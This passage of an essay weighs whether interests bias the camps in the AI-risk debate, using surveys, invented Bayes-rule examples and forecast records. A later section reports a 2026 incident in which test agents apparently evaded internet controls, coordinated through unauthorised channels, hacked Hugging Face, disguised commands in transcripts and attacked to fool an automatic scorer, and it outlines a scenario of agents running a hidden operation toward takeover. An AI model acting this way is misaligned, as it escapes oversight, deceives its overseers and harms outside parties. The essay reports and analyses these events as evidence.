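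|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers responded to most of these statements very differently from everyone else, while academics and people in industry gave similar answers. If company salaries made people dismiss the danger, we would expect a bigger gap between academics and industry. People in industry were also the most doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI, which doesn't fit the theory that the industry talks up AGI for profit, at least in the case of its engineers.

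However, the groups are tiny. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that paid for the study. Many academics also take company money, as Abdalla and Abdalla found, so comparing academics with industry may understate the effect of money.

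The survey also can't show whether the job or the opinion came first. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated is unlikely to apply for a job preventing them, so the safety researchers' opinions would probably differ from those of the other respondents even if their work had never changed anyone's mind.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't know it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry may have led to their knowledge.

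Field's survey included an experiment that could separate cause from effect. Each participant was randomly given one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years in a field might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds simply by reading the arguments.

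*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines people's reasons rather than their jobs. It takes statements about AI risk from a popular podcast and sorts the disagreements by whether they concern definitions, facts, causes or morals. This helps show where two arguments differ, but we can't tell from a guest's stated reasons whether the guest's shares or friends made those reasons attractive.

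### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had already brought the two sides together in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, made forecasts and argued (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were experts found through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

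At the start, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates.

Laziness and misunderstanding don't seem to explain the gap. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point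 gap by only about 1.2 points.

They differed much more about the long run. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of AI causing some very bad outcome over the next thousand years, 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

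These dates reflected more general habits of thought. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

The finding most relevant to a genealogist is that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could mean that people follow their friends, but a sensible person who trusts her colleagues to notice good evidence would also give weight to their changes of mind. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement comes from motives unrelated to evidence.

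Their design couldn't settle that, because the groups differed in too many ways. The worried participants had a different profession from most of the sceptics, different friends, and a connection with a funder that shared their concern. One reader of the results argued that the worried group also had more at stake, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses almost nothing by moving from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent. That is a plausible reason to suspect the worried group more, but it is a guess about motives, and superforecasters have a reputation for good judgement to protect.

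Another reader thought the worried group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting something that had never happened. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history is a bad guide, so the group's reliance on theory may come from its position rather than its temperament.

### How closed are the circles?

There is more evidence about whom AI safety researchers know than about how their friends affect them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers in a few cities who share offices, homes, friends and partners, and donors close to effective altruism who pay for much of the field's training and research. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) One researcher who was hiring for his team said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. Another asked colleagues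 why they didn't publish in ordinary academic venues, and a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

This is good evidence that the field attracts people who already worry about AI. Transformer also reports that many leading researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join. If they remember correctly, they worried about AI before they had a job in AI safety, so the salary didn't cause the worry, though it may make the worry harder to give up.

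Safety researchers also suspect each other of letting funding shape their work. Dan Hendrycks attributes the popularity of research on the inner workings of AI models partly to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them.

AI ethics researchers, too, collaborate mostly with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety and ethics, then looked at who had written papers together. They found that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were within their own field, compared with 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The separation was greater than chance would produce.

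The two camps are about equally insular on this measure. But people tend to write papers with others who study the same thing, and a chemist who works only with chemists isn't necessarily biased. The division is also less sharp than it looks from these percentages, because 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller measured who works together, and co-authors can disagree about whether AI will kill everyone.

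The closest equivalent for industry concerns citations. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, papers with company funding cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average paper did. According to the full title, these papers are more insular than others, but papers with public or charitable money, and papers with no funding, cited papers in their own funding category even more disproportionately. An engineer with a company grant may also fear AI, so these citations are very weak evidence about industry optimists.

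A former OpenAI researcher gave Transformer a more relevant account, saying the company made it much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. If so, OpenAI's papers could make its staff look more optimistic than they are, much as drug companies' published trials make their drugs look better than they are. But this is one anonymous person's account of one company, and a count of the papers OpenAI held back would be far better evidence.

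### What is missing for each camp

The table shows what these studies, and those in earlier sections, can say about each explanation.

| Camp | Interest changes belief | People join a camp they agree with | Funders or employers select |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | No direct test | Researchers' own accounts in Transformer; Field's survey is compatible with it | Reporting on donors and hiring in Transformer |
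| AI ethics scholars | No direct test | Roytburg and Miller's figures are compatible with it | Abdalla and Abdalla counted grants, but not rejected applicants |
| Sceptics | No direct test | No evidence in these studies | No evidence in these studies |
| Industry optimists | No direct test; drug trials offer only a loose comparison | No evidence in these studies | One former employee's account of OpenAI |

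AI safety looks the most insular of the four camps partly because journalists and researchers have studied it most closely. None of these studies examines whom venture capitalists socialise with, or whether sceptical podcasters would lose friends by changing their minds. So the evidence doesn't show whether the camps are equally biased or some are more biased than others.

A better study would follow people over time. Researchers could ask several hundred computer scientists for their forecasts every year, and record who applies for jobs at AI companies and safety organisations. They could compare the people who got the jobs with similar applicants who narrowly missed out. If both groups held the same views when they applied, and only the successful applicants moved towards their employer's position afterwards, the job probably changed their minds.

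## What is left to believe when every side's word is discounted?

Until someone runs a study like that, readers have to decide for themselves how far to discount each camp. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how a given discount affects their beliefs. To do this, they treat a person's statement as evidence, like a reading from an instrument that may be faulty.

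### An invented example

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. To take account of a statement, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the statement is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

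new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

To use illustrative figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe. She then hears from a safety advocate and a sceptic, both unbiased, who have not influenced each other. The advocate would assert the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the assertion multiplies her odds by 4.5. The sceptic would deny it with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false, so the denial multiplies her odds by about 0.22. The two statements cancel out, and she is back at 20 per cent.

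Now suppose a critic persuades her that the advocate would have been just as likely to raise the alarm if the claim were false. The probability of the warning is then 0.9 either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it gives her no reason to change her belief. This is an example of what Kahane calls an off-track process. A partial bias would weaken the evidence without eliminating it. For example, the advocate might raise the alarm with probability 0.6 even if the claim were false, and the sceptic might deny it with probability 0.7 even if it were true.

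| What the reader does | Advocate's ratio | Sceptic's ratio | Her final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts both | 4.5 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Debunks both completely | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Debunks only the advocate | 1 | 0.22 | about 5% |
| Debunks only the sceptic | 4.5 | 1 | about 53% |
| Discounts both in part | 1.5 | 0.78 | about 23% |

A reader who debunks only the advocate ends up at 5 per cent, while one who debunks only the sceptic ends up at 53 per cent. Both have heard the same two people and know the same things about AI, so the whole gap comes from whose motives they chose to examine. A critic can therefore change readers' beliefs a lot by giving an accurate history of one camp and saying nothing about the other.

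If the reader discounts both witnesses, she returns to the 20 per cent she started with, not to zero. Answering the critic with "you too" doesn't make the advocate's testimony credible again, but discrediting that testimony doesn't show that AI is safe either. The advocate's warning would be evidence against danger only if the advocate were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was.

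A reader can treat both witnesses fairly and still discount one more than the other. In the example of partial bias, the sceptic's denial is discounted more than the advocate's warning, which is why the result is slightly above 20 per cent. She is being fair if she asks of each witness how likely that person would be to make the same claim if it were false. The answers may differ, but she needs evidence for the difference, and nobody has yet measured the biases of the AI camps well enough to provide much.

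The same question applies to the other two camps. An investor who would deny the danger even if it were real has a ratio near 1. An AI ethics scholar who calls talk of extinction a distraction may also be near 1 on this claim, since she might think present harms more urgent whether or not the risk is real. But her report that a program misclassifies dark-skinned women could have a very high ratio, because she would be unlikely to publish it if it were false and easy to disprove.

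If the reader got her starting figure of 20 per cent from essays by safety advocates, debunking those advocates should change that figure too. She would be counting the essays twice if she also treated them as new evidence.

### Speaking against one's interest

Statements that hurt the speaker can be stronger evidence than the routine statements of either camp. Suppose the head of an AI company tells investors that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and expects to lose business by saying so. Such people seldom speak up, so the probability of hearing this might be only 0.3 if the claim is true. But if it is only 0.05 when the claim is false, the statement is six times as likely when the claim is true, and hearing it raises the claim's probability from 20 per cent to 60 per cent. The unbiased advocate's statement would raise it less, although the advocate was three times as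 likely as the executive to speak if the claim was true.

The principle also works in the other direction. If a safety researcher whose grant depends on AI being dangerous reports that an alarming experiment was a mistake, that report deserves more belief than the same report from an investor.

One objection is that the sacrifice may not be real. In June 2026 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said that being called "too dangerous" may be good marketing for the leading AI firms, according to Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026). If he is right, companies might often issue such warnings without believing them. If the 0.05 in the example rises to 0.25, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.2, and the reader moves from 20 per cent to 23 instead of 60. So she has to ask what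 the speaker actually gave up to make the statement. Hinton, for example, gave up a job at Google.

Warnings also count for less when advocates copy each other. Three unbiased advocates' warnings would raise a reader's estimate from 20 per cent to about 96 if each had reached their view independently, but only to 53 if two of them were repeating the first. Real camps fall between these cases. Safety advocates read the same essays and work in the same offices, and sceptics quote each other's arguments too. A long list of signatures under a single sentence, like the 2023 statement on extinction, is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations.

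### What happened to Hugging Face

A reader who distrusts everyone can look for facts that people with different interests all report. Less than two weeks after Delangue's remark about marketing, AI agents broke into his company.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an intrusion by a large group of AI agents, programs that can carry out long series of actions by themselves. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not yet know which model had powered the agents or whose they were.

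OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It had been running a test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to exploit a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other companies' systems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

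The third account came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Each party had something to gain from its version. Hugging Face admitted to two weaknesses in how it processed datasets, and a breach is less embarrassing if the attacker is a new kind rather than an ordinary one. It also promotes open models, and it pointed out that it had used one to analyse the attack because commercial models had refused to help. METR and Redwood might welcome proof that the dangers they study are real. But Hugging Face can't have meant to advertise OpenAI's models, because it didn't know that OpenAI was involved.

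OpenAI's account mixes admissions with something close to boasting. It wrote that its models are now "powerful, persistent, and collaborative" enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. TechCentral.ie's *Agentic AI* argues that describing such an event as an AI "escaping containment" flatters AI companies. Some people on social media went further and called the event a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose columnist discloses a fiancé at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners, and that OpenAI had not noticed for several days.

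That reply is persuasive because the admissions about OpenAI's staff make poor advertising. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the admissions that one of OpenAI's teams had seen forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May, and that the people who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not understand what had been happening. Even if OpenAI confessed only because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, the confession would be less admirable but no less credible. A company that fears exposure has more reason to admit a real breach, but no more reason to invent one.

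The three accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation for its own report, and the investigators worked mostly from records that OpenAI gave them. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also asked for the review and limited the dates it covered. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after the last of those dates. When the investigators' report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation.

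Some of the records were unreliable too. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out errors or even deception in that analysis.

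These faults cast much more doubt on the details than on the main event. Hugging Face had its own logs, and it published its account before anyone could have coordinated a story with it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards. No court has tested the allegations, and some of them rest on what OpenAI told investigators, so the lawsuit adds little new evidence. But it gives OpenAI a strong motive to dispute whatever it can in the story.

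So even a reader who trusts none of these parties has good reason to believe that OpenAI's agents got past its controls, cooperated in ways it had not authorised and broke into another company, and that OpenAI failed to stop them in time.

The accounts agree less about why the agents did it. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to work out the flags. In their written reasoning, agents mostly said they were attacking instead to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

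### The same breach, two forecasts

Delangue's company was the victim, yet in November 2026 he still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "near zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, drew almost the opposite conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

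Genealogists could explain both opinions by the speakers' interests. Delangue sells a platform for open models, and Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Cotra works at METR, which exists to study such dangers. But a reader who sets aside both opinions can still ask how probable the breach was on each view of AI.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an incident like this had a probability of 0.6 if advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe and 0.3 if it doesn't. The ratio is 2, which would raise a 20 per cent probability of serious risk to about 33 per cent. The ratio should be much closer to 1 for someone who thinks a breach was bound to happen once a company gave capable hacking agents impossible tasks and weak barriers. Olson (2026) takes roughly this view in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. She blames inadequate safeguards and thinks that calling the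 agents a civilisation or a conspiracy distracts from human failures at OpenAI.

Even if her explanation is correct, it isn't very reassuring, because companies could be just as careless with stronger systems. How much that matters depends on what those systems will be able to do. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. He also traces the industry's behaviour to a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology. Researchers can test the claim about uneven abilities, so it could lower a reader's estimate of the danger, but the ideology might produce the same behaviour whether or not the danger is real.

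In Cotra's scenario, more capable agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and draw later models into it. The company hands over more and more of its work to those models, until the agents control the company. By then governments and armies may depend on the same systems. None of the three accounts of the breach shows that these later steps would follow. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The breach is much better evidence about large cyberattacks than about extinction, which would require agents to overcome many more obstacles than one company's defences.

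### Forecasts that have come due

Readers can also compare what people predicted with what happened, wherever their beliefs came from, as Luu did with Zitron and the futurists. In 2022 a forecasting tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and others superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores for the first 38 questions with known answers.

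Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four measures of progress, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

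This counts against the superforecasters on the speed of AI, and most of the sceptics in the institute's eight-week debate were superforecasters. But the four results all reflect the same surge in language models, so they are closer to one test than to four. The two groups were about equally accurate across the full set of questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, and neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat a simple prediction that nothing would change. The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk, so readers can't yet decide whose opinion about extinction to adopt by picking out the best short-term forecasters.

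Worried forecasters' predictions have been tested too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions from 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to something as bad as extinction. If such people simply believed the industry's hype, they should have overestimated AI progress. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40 per cent, and the best AI system scored 40.7. They overestimated the result on one programming test, predicting 88 per cent against an actual 80.9, but underestimated it in cybersecurity competitions, predicting 62 against an actual 82. They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion.

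The survey's respondents overestimated how much the American public would worry. Their median forecast was that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. Few respondents dismissed the danger from AI, so the survey can't show that worried forecasters do better than sceptics. Respondents who expected AI to match human workers at everything by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later.

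Some forecasters have changed their minds as results came in. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that two forecasters who wrote AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, moved their predictions for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their social circle had hardly changed, so it can't easily explain movement in both directions. The superforecasters also seem to have adjusted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

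A forecast tests rival views only if they predict different things. In the same survey, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage tasks of between three and four hours at that success rate. Because their forecasts were so close, the result, which will soon be known, will barely help us choose between their views.

Cotra made a riskier prediction at the end of August 2026, that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. She came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, which is a better reason to take the prediction seriously than her employer is to dismiss it. An operation that stayed hidden would leave no public record, so outside testers would have to check the prediction by trying to get agents to set one up under controlled conditions. If the best agents still fail clearly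 in March 2027, she was wrong about the pace. Success would prove wrong any sceptic who had called it impossible, but it wouldn't show that the later steps to a takeover would follow.
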